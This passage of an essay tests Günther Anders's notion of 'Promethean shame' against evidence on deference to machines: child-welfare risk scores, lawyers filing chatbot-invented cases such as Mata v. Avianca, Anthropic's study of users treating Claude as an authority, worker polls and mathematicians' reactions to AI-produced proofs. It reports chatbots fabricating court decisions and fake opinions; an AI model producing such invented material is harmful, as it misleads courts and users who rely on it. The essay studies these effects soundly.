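Judges also follow mistaken advice from people. In Maryland, the people who worked out recommended sentences sometimes made errors. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were too harsh. They evidently judged the advice by its content and accepted it when it suited them.

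De-Arteaga and colleagues studied Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call screeners take reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that uses county records about the family to give the screener a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or higher, the program labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

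For some time, a fault fed the program incorrect data, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have set this up as an experiment. They examined 11,802 reports from before and after the program was introduced, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

The screeners took notice of the program. They investigated 58% of the reports that it would have labelled mandatory before it arrived, and 71% afterwards. But they investigated only 66% of the reports that displayed the label, and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They dropped the other 43% of the mistakenly labelled reports, although they had to ask a supervisor each time.

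The screeners were even better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families and accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second.

They could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. They had also learned the job before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start later would be as independent. Anders might expect the shame to be stronger in people who have never worked without the machine.

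The screeners' independence appears to have narrowed a racial gap in investigations. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that if the county had followed the scores alone, it would have investigated reports about black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was nine points.

The program took in far more records than any screener could read during a call, and its label used the word "mandatory". Screeners prone to feeling inferior to machines could easily have felt that way here. Some may have, though nobody asked them, but as a group they still contradicted the label about a third of the time.

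### Invented cases in court filings

The most notorious examples of people deferring to AI at work come from lawyers. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, including names and quotations, and people have cited these in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which the use of AI was only alleged.

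The list grew from about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found 117 so far in the fourth. The later figures may still rise as he adds decisions he missed.

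Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline. If he is right, the decline doesn't show that people have become more careful, because a lawyer who never checks anything will get caught less often if his chatbot invents fewer cases.

The list can't show how common unchecked use is either, because nobody knows how many people used AI for their filings without getting into trouble. The 2,334 failures would be alarming if ten thousand people had done so, but they would be a very good record if ten million had. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

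The list is more informative about who gets caught. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In Canada, 83% of the decisions in a similar collection involved people without a lawyer, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford quoted by Willison, explains that most Americans can't afford a lawyer and free or cheap AI is what they have. A tenant fighting eviction who knows nothing about housing law isn't giving up her own judgement when she copies a chatbot's argument. Her choice is also reasonable in some ways, since the chief justice of the Quebec Superior Court has observed that self-represented people now submit better-written documents, though with more fictitious references. The tenant can see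 that the writing has improved, but she may not know how to check the references.

Lawyers have less excuse, since they know how to look up a case. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline had a research subscription with limited access to federal decisions, so one of them used ChatGPT instead. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned these, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, citing their "conscious avoidance", and fined them and their firm $5,000.

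This was plainly overreliance, because a few minutes with a law library would have shown that the cases were fake. But it had ordinary causes, a poor subscription and a wish to avoid work. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, reviewed 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that most of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms, where there may be no colleague to check a draft.

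The *Mata* lawyers' behaviour after the discovery looks more like shame, since ashamed people hide, but they were hiding from a judge who could punish them. So was another lawyer, whom Colorado suspended after he found fake cases in his own filing, said nothing to the court and then blamed an intern. All of them were hiding a failure to do a lawyer's job, and they would have had the same reason to hide it if an intern really had made the cases up.

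### People who call a chatbot "Master"

Chatbot users sometimes say in the conversation how they see the machine, which lawyers seldom do in court. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They wanted to find out how often a conversation might leave people with false beliefs, or with value judgements and actions that weren't really their own, a risk they called disempowerment potential.

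A smaller Claude model first removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on measures including "authority projection", which means treating the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or final. Anthropic published the rates in its own summary of the research.

| Grade | How the user treats the AI | How common |
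|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or an equal, with whom the user freely disagrees | Nearly all conversations |
| Mild | Now and then as the authority on a subject ("you're the expert on this") | About 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | Regularly as a better judge than the user ("you know better than me") | About 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority to which the user submits | About 1 in 3,900 |

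The mild grade describes ordinary trust, like the trust people place in a plumber. The moderate grade, which was the rarest, is closest to what Anders's argument requires because it describes people who consistently rank their own judgement below the machine's.

The severe grade was about twice as common as the moderate one, which is odd, because we would expect fewer people at each stage if they gradually lost confidence in themselves. Part of the reason seems to be that many of the severe cases were playful. Sharma and colleagues describe users who called Claude "Master" and themselves its "dog" in role play, and computer code with the comment "Problem solved, my master". The grading model also mistakenly included another common group, in which users had ordered Claude to call *them* master.

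Some users wrote that they were "useless without Master", and a few may have meant it. These records contain no closer example of a person who feels worthless beside a machine. But people have long wanted masters, and found them in gurus, priests and husbands. Someone who begs a chatbot to command him wants it to fill that old human role, whereas T., as Anders described him, wanted to be a machine himself.

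One result connects ranking the machine above oneself with being harmed by following it. Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, those with more authority projection were more likely to contain signs that harm had occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent. This is a correlation, and the same model graded both authority projection and harm from the same conversation. A user who wrote "tell me what to do" might have raised both grades.

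The regrets don't sound like Promethean shame, because these people had deferred to the machine and then concluded that their own judgement was better. After sending Claude's messages to partners or relatives, they wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some also blamed themselves and cried, but they were upset at having let a machine speak for them.

Loneliness may explain more of this deference than a sense of inferiority does. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. In about a quarter of the conversations with marked dependence on Claude, the user had no working support from other people. A man who asks a chatbot whether to ring his estranged daughter may do so because he has nobody else to ask.

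Disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and was below 1% in software development. If people deferred out of awe at the machine's abilities, we might expect the opposite, since Claude's advantage over most people is easier to see in programming than in relationships. But the comparison is somewhat skewed, because the researchers were looking for decisions that involve a person's values, and few programming questions do.

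Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential and the factors that tend to accompany it, including authority projection, became more common overall. Anders would have predicted something like this as machines improved. But the people who leave ratings may have changed during that year, or become more willing to confide in a chatbot, and the researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

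Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the company's models graded conversations with its own product. Anthropic had an interest in low figures, though it published the unfavorable finding that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with disempowerment potential. Outsiders can try the researchers' grading instructions on other chatbots, but they can't inspect the original conversations.

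In the researchers' comparison, over 95% of the model's grades were within one grade of the human readers' grades. This is a loose standard with only four grades, because a model that called every conversation "mild" would be within one grade of the right answer for all but the severe cases. The first step also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been graded. The rates are therefore best read as rough estimates for one chatbot in one week.

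### Workload, defaults, liability and targets

An employer can get people to follow a machine without changing what they think of themselves, most simply by giving them too much work. An insurance clerk might receive 60 claims a day, each with a recommendation from a program, and need 15 minutes to check one properly. In an eight-hour day she can check 32 at most, so she has to accept the other 28 recommendations unchecked, however highly she thinks of her own judgement. If her employer hired a second clerk, they could check every claim, and much of the apparent deference might disappear. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too much on software.

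Defaults make it easier to follow the machine than to depart from it. In Allegheny County, a screener could investigate a "mandatory" report on her own authority but needed permission to drop it. The Post Office imposed a much harsher default with the declarations it demanded from sub-postmasters.

A default can lead people to follow a machine they never decided to consult. In 2026 a senior prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case in the High Court. According to the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the *Guardian* understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. Search engines now often put such an answer above the ordinary results. A hurried reader may copy it without realising that a machine wrote it, in which case feeling inferior to the machine can hardly be her reason.

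Liability gives people a reason to follow a machine even when they think it is wrong. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI program had spotted it. A radiologist who knows this may order another scan to protect herself, even if she privately thinks the program is a nuisance.

Following a machine can also protect people from blame. Albright later compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation based on the risk score with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright argues that a judge who releases someone takes less blame for a later crime if an official tool advised the release. On this account, judges follow the tool because they worry about voters and newspapers, and they would have the same motive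 to follow a committee.

Managers can also make agreement with the machine part of the job. The company naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used a program to forecast how many days an elderly patient would need in a rehabilitation centre. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the medical news site STAT that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, and that employees who strayed from it risked losing their jobs. The company replied that the program was only a guide and did not determine what naviHealth would pay for.

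On a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so staff who met that target would have matched the program almost perfectly. Someone who saw only the figures might think the staff were in awe of the program. Their agreement would need a deeper explanation only if it had continued after the company dropped the target.

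## Surveys and interviews: what people say they feel about capable machines

Records of people's work seldom include how they felt, so pollsters and interviewers ask them. Most polls about AI focus on jobs, but a worker can fear losing her job without thinking less of herself.

### Fear of becoming obsolete

Anders called human beings antiquated, and the polling company Gallup uses a similar word, "obsolete", when it asks American workers about their jobs. In August 2026, 27% said they worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* adds that the figure was 13% in 2017, and that 34% of workers under 45 now have this worry, compared with 19% of older workers. Gallup (2026) surveyed only 507 workers,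 so chance could explain much of the rise since last year, but hardly the doubling since 2017.

Gallup (2023) asked workers whether they worried about their job becoming obsolete, in a list that also covered losing benefits, wages or hours and being laid off. Someone answering that list is probably thinking about money. The question is also about the job rather than the worker's ability, and a typesetter who lost his trade to computers could still believe he was an excellent typesetter.

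A different wording gives a much higher figure. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up* (2026) reports a poll by the testing company ETS and The Harris Poll, in which 58% of workers feared becoming obsolete themselves because they lacked the necessary skills. That sounds closer to shame, since the defect is now in the worker. But 68% said training was hard to afford and 63% struggled to find time for it, so many of them seem to have had in mind a defect that a course could fix, rather than the unchangeable fact of having been born.

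More people expect AI to take jobs in general than fear for their own. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of 3,488 American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the same survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That figure jumped from 38% to 52% between late 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has hardly moved since, though unease kept rising among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, 2026). AI has improved enormously in that time, so if unease simply followed the quality of the machines, as Anders might have expected, the overall figure should have kept rising too.

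Survey results conflict on whether using AI makes people more afraid. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Job loss was the most common worry, with 64% at least somewhat worried about it. The figure was 54% among people who used AI at work every day and 70% among those who never used AI. But Gallup found in surveys of employees between 2023 and early 2026 that frequent users were more afraid of losing their own jobs, except where their employer had well-structured management practices. That exception makes sense if people fear what their employer will do with AI. It is hard to explain if the machine's excellence upsets them, because good management does not make the machine less capable.

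### What people think machines do better

YouGov also asked how well AI could perform 14 tasks at work. Three-quarters of people thought it was as good as humans or better at research, while 44% thought so of service and support. The published figures combine "as good" with "better", so we can't tell how many people rated AI above humans. But the answers varied a lot by task, as they would if people were judging AI on its merits.

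People were also more willing to use AI for tasks they thought it did well, as justified trust predicts. Yet nearly half wanted no AI in their own work even for research and data analysis, the tasks respondents thought it did best. So at least a fifth of all respondents must have thought AI was as good as people at research and still wanted none of it in their own jobs. People can evidently think highly of a machine without deferring to it.

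Anthropic asked about cognitive dependency, meaning that people become unable to think for themselves, and 56% were worried about it. About a fifth of the worried people said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. So the people who relied on AI most were, if anything, less worried about dependency. Anthropic did not ask whether people trusted AI more than themselves, which would have been closer to deference.

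### Interviews with professionals

In an interview, people can describe feelings that no pollster thought to ask about. For a study published in December, Anthropic (2025) had its chatbot, Claude, interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 1,000 came from a general range of occupations, 125 from creative professions and 125 from science. Anthropic recruited them through websites where people do small jobs for pay, and acknowledged that they might like AI more than most workers do. They may also have been polite about AI because an AI was asking the questions.

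In the general group, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and 70% of the creative group mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought of it. Mentioning stigma doesn't mean that they felt ashamed. One fact-checker stays quiet about using AI because of how colleagues feel about it, which is sensible given the penalty that experimenters have measured.

Relief was common, and 86% of the general group said that AI saved them time. A social media manager felt less stressed, and a photographer's editing time fell from 12 weeks to about three. Others were proud of what they could do without AI. A fiction writer thought that an AI's novel might be technically brilliant but would lack the nuances only a human could give it. In Carrier Management (2026), Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator, explains that she makes her own PowerPoint slides because she took time to learn how. T. would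 have been ashamed of those slides if a machine could make better ones.

Some people were fairly indifferent. An office assistant compared AI to the typewriter and the computer, and hoped it would likewise just help people do more. An interpreter expected AI to replace most interpreters and was preparing to learn another trade. The interpreter sounds like someone leaving a shrinking industry, and doesn't say that interpreters deserve to be replaced.

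Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 people, and found both hope and concern. These people were helping to build the machines that might replace them, so they had more reason than most to be proud of those machines.

The clearest hint of shame came from a musician who said "I hate to admit it" before conceding that software had most of the control over the music. All 125 people in the creative group had said they wanted to stay in control, yet one artist put the AI's share of the ideas at 60%. If people defer to machines because they are ashamed, the shame should come first, but the musician deferred and then felt bad about it. The musician also still believed that musicians ought to make the decisions, whereas Anders's deserter would have been glad to hand them over.

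### The mathematicians

Scientists in Anthropic's interviews mostly thought AI was not good enough. In 79% of their interviews, the main obstacle was unreliability. A mathematician complained that checking AI's work used up the time it saved. Yet 91% of the scientists wanted more help from AI, and many hoped for a machine that could produce new ideas.

Mathematicians got such a machine ten months later. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model, with proofs or partial proofs for more than 350 open problems, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Some later had to be corrected or withdrawn, as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports, but nobody doubted that the model had done a great deal of mathematics that people had failed to do.

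Many mathematicians were grief-stricken. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, cried so hard that he woke his daughter. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her favourite problem. Matt Zaremsky, who had worked on one conjecture for four years, compared his work to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, and the release to a company dynamiting the site, handing over the bones and driving off. Like Lee Sedol, these people missed an activity they had loved, but they didn't think less of it, or of themselves for having done it, because a machine was faster.

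Others were angry. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had named no authors, which he said implied that mathematics was no longer a human endeavour. He also pointed out that the models had learned to reason by copying work that mathematicians had published for free. Anders thought people felt small because almost nobody could claim to have made the machines, but Wilton claims part of the credit for mathematicians.

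Wilton's is one of six reactions at the top of that page, and none of the six mathematicians says he is ashamed. Nicholas Williams is sad that solving problems will no longer set mathematicians apart, and Henry Bradford is bewildered. Xiaolei Wu, who had tried several times to settle one of the problems with ChatGPT, supposed he had lacked the newest model or enough computing time. Someone ashamed of his own mind would be unlikely to blame either. But these reactions are only weak evidence against shame, because the mathematicians signed them, and an ashamed person would be less likely to send one in.

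Wu also noticed colleagues insisting that the solved problems in their own fields had not been very important. Anders would probably have called this disguised shame, but people also play down a loss when they are merely disappointed, and some of the problems may really have been minor.

Roman Sauer, another of the six, warned against retreating to whatever still seems distinctively human. The people in Santoro and Monin's experiments did that after reading about AI. Sauer thought such a retreat would leave mathematicians with a shrinking role, and wanted them to take a much broader view of their work instead. He was stunned by the machine's creativity, and noticed that two of its solutions used a technique from his own papers.

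Giovanni Mongardi came closest to Anders's picture of deference when he imagined mathematicians demoted to priests of a "Machine-God", interpreting its pronouncements for everyone else. People who fear demotion usually think they deserve their current rank, so this sounds more like humiliation than shame. Mathematicians would also be justified in trusting many of the pronouncements, because about 300 of the proofs had passed formal verification, in which a computer program checks every step.

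Not everyone was upset. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, mocked a group of mathematicians who had protested that nobody asked for this work. He thought mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas once they understood them. Before the release, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he was impressed when ChatGPT constructed an example he needed for his research. He could admire the machine without feeling small, perhaps because he was still working on his own project.

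Surprisingly, none of these mathematicians or professionals says they envy the machine's speed or memory, and Chu seems to have wanted to go slowly.

### Ashamed of using AI

People report shame about using AI. In FARSIGHT's *Chat-shaming*, an essayist describes feeling uneasy about posting a text that a chatbot wrote, and says the unease would persist even if nobody could ever find out. The essayist is ashamed of having cheated, like the AI users Nicholas Carr described. This seems different from the shame Anders described, although neither needs an audience.

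*Emotional Responses to AI Use* (Cipriani, Menicucci and colleagues, 2026) introduces a nine-question survey that measures shame and guilt about using AI tools, and the feeling of being an impostor. People who felt more guilt or felt more like impostors used AI less often, while people who felt more shame used it more often.

The result for shame fits the view that shame causes deference, but it could also arise if using AI causes shame. The participants were ashamed of using AI, and people who use it every day have more occasion to feel that way. Cipriani and colleagues questioned each group only once, so they can't tell whether the shame or the use came first.

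### Whether people want to be made

Anders claimed that people would rather have been made than born. If he was right, they should welcome technology that lets engineers improve them. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about a computer chip in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. 20% would want one for themselves, and 78% would not. More than half thought widespread use of such chips would be bad for society, while 13% thought it would be good.

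People were much keener on medical uses. In the same survey, 77% favoured brain implants to help paralysed people move. In a 2018 Pew survey, 72% said it was appropriate to change an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but only 19% said the same about making the baby more intelligent. Most people accept engineering that brings a body up to a human standard but reject engineering that goes beyond it. Someone ashamed of having been born rather than made should feel almost the opposite, since even a perfectly healthy baby has the defect Anders had in mind.

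The reasons people gave point the same way. Pew asked them to choose between two statements about brain chips. Most chose the one saying that the chips would meddle with nature and cross a line, and fewer chose the one saying that humans are always trying to better themselves and that this was no different. Some of the people who refused a chip may have been afraid of surgery, or of the company that made it, but a person who wanted to be a product would be unlikely to object that the chip was unnatural.

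Anders's defenders could reply that he was describing how people were changing. In 2016, 32% of Americans told Pew they would want a similar brain chip, more than in 2021. Pew worded the two questions differently, so this may not be a real fall, but it isn't a sign of growing enthusiasm. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and people may feel differently now.

Saying yes to a chip wouldn't prove shame, because a student may want one to pass her exams. Questions about policy are even weaker evidence. For example, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) includes a question about whether people support a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", but someone can oppose a ban without wanting to be enhanced.

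Reactions to weight-loss drugs also count against Anders, who thought that people had come to be ashamed of an untreated body. FARSIGHT notes that some users of drugs such as Ozempic have met with anger and scorn from people who think they cheated. These critics look down on the treated body and admire people who became thin by effort.

### Measuring a shame that hides

Surveys and interviews will underestimate this shame if people hide it, as Anders said they do. But questionnaires do detect other kinds of shame that people hide. Millisecond's *The Experience of Shame Scale (ESS)* describes a 25-question scale that psychologists use with people who have depression, eating disorders or post-traumatic stress. Some questions are about hiding itself, such as whether the person has tried to conceal what sort of person they are.

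Privacy also helps. In 2008 Frauke Kreuter and colleagues asked university graduates about embarrassing matters such as failed courses, and compared their answers with the university's records. The graduates answered more honestly on a website than to an interviewer on the telephone. Pew and YouGov also use online questionnaires, so they are fairly well placed to ask about shame before machines.

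A chatbot may be either a good or a very bad interviewer on this subject. The people in Gale Lucas's experiment were less guarded with a computer, but if Anders was right that people feel ashamed in front of machines, they would be especially reluctant to admit that shame to one.

Anthropic released the transcripts of the 1,250 interviews, so anyone who believes that people feel Promethean shame can look for it there. *What 81,000 people* reports on a much larger set of Anthropic interviews, with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. If one in ten thousand of those users would mention the feeling unprompted, it should turn up about eight times.

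Psychologists don't appear to have a validated scale of Promethean shame. The questionnaire by Cipriani and colleagues comes closest, but it measures shame about using AI. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) discusses a scale for nearly the opposite feeling, that humans are superior to artificial agents. A low score doesn't show shame, because a person may think humans are no better than machines and not mind.

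Researchers could adapt an existing shame scale, as *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) did to measure how ashamed people felt in connection with creative work. Its statements, such as "I felt ashamed", don't specify what people were ashamed of. A scale for Anders's idea would need statements like "I would rather have been designed than born" and "Next to a good machine, I feel there is something wrong with me". Having people also rate the second statement with "a brilliant colleague" in place of "a good machine" would show whether they respond differently to machines than to other people.

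The researchers would then have to check that the scale measured something new. If general shame scores predicted people's scores on the scale almost perfectly, the scale would only be picking out people who are ashamed of most things. They would also need to check that it wasn't measuring envy or fear of losing a job. Finally, they could give the same machine advice to high and low scorers of equal skill and see whether the high scorers followed it more often.
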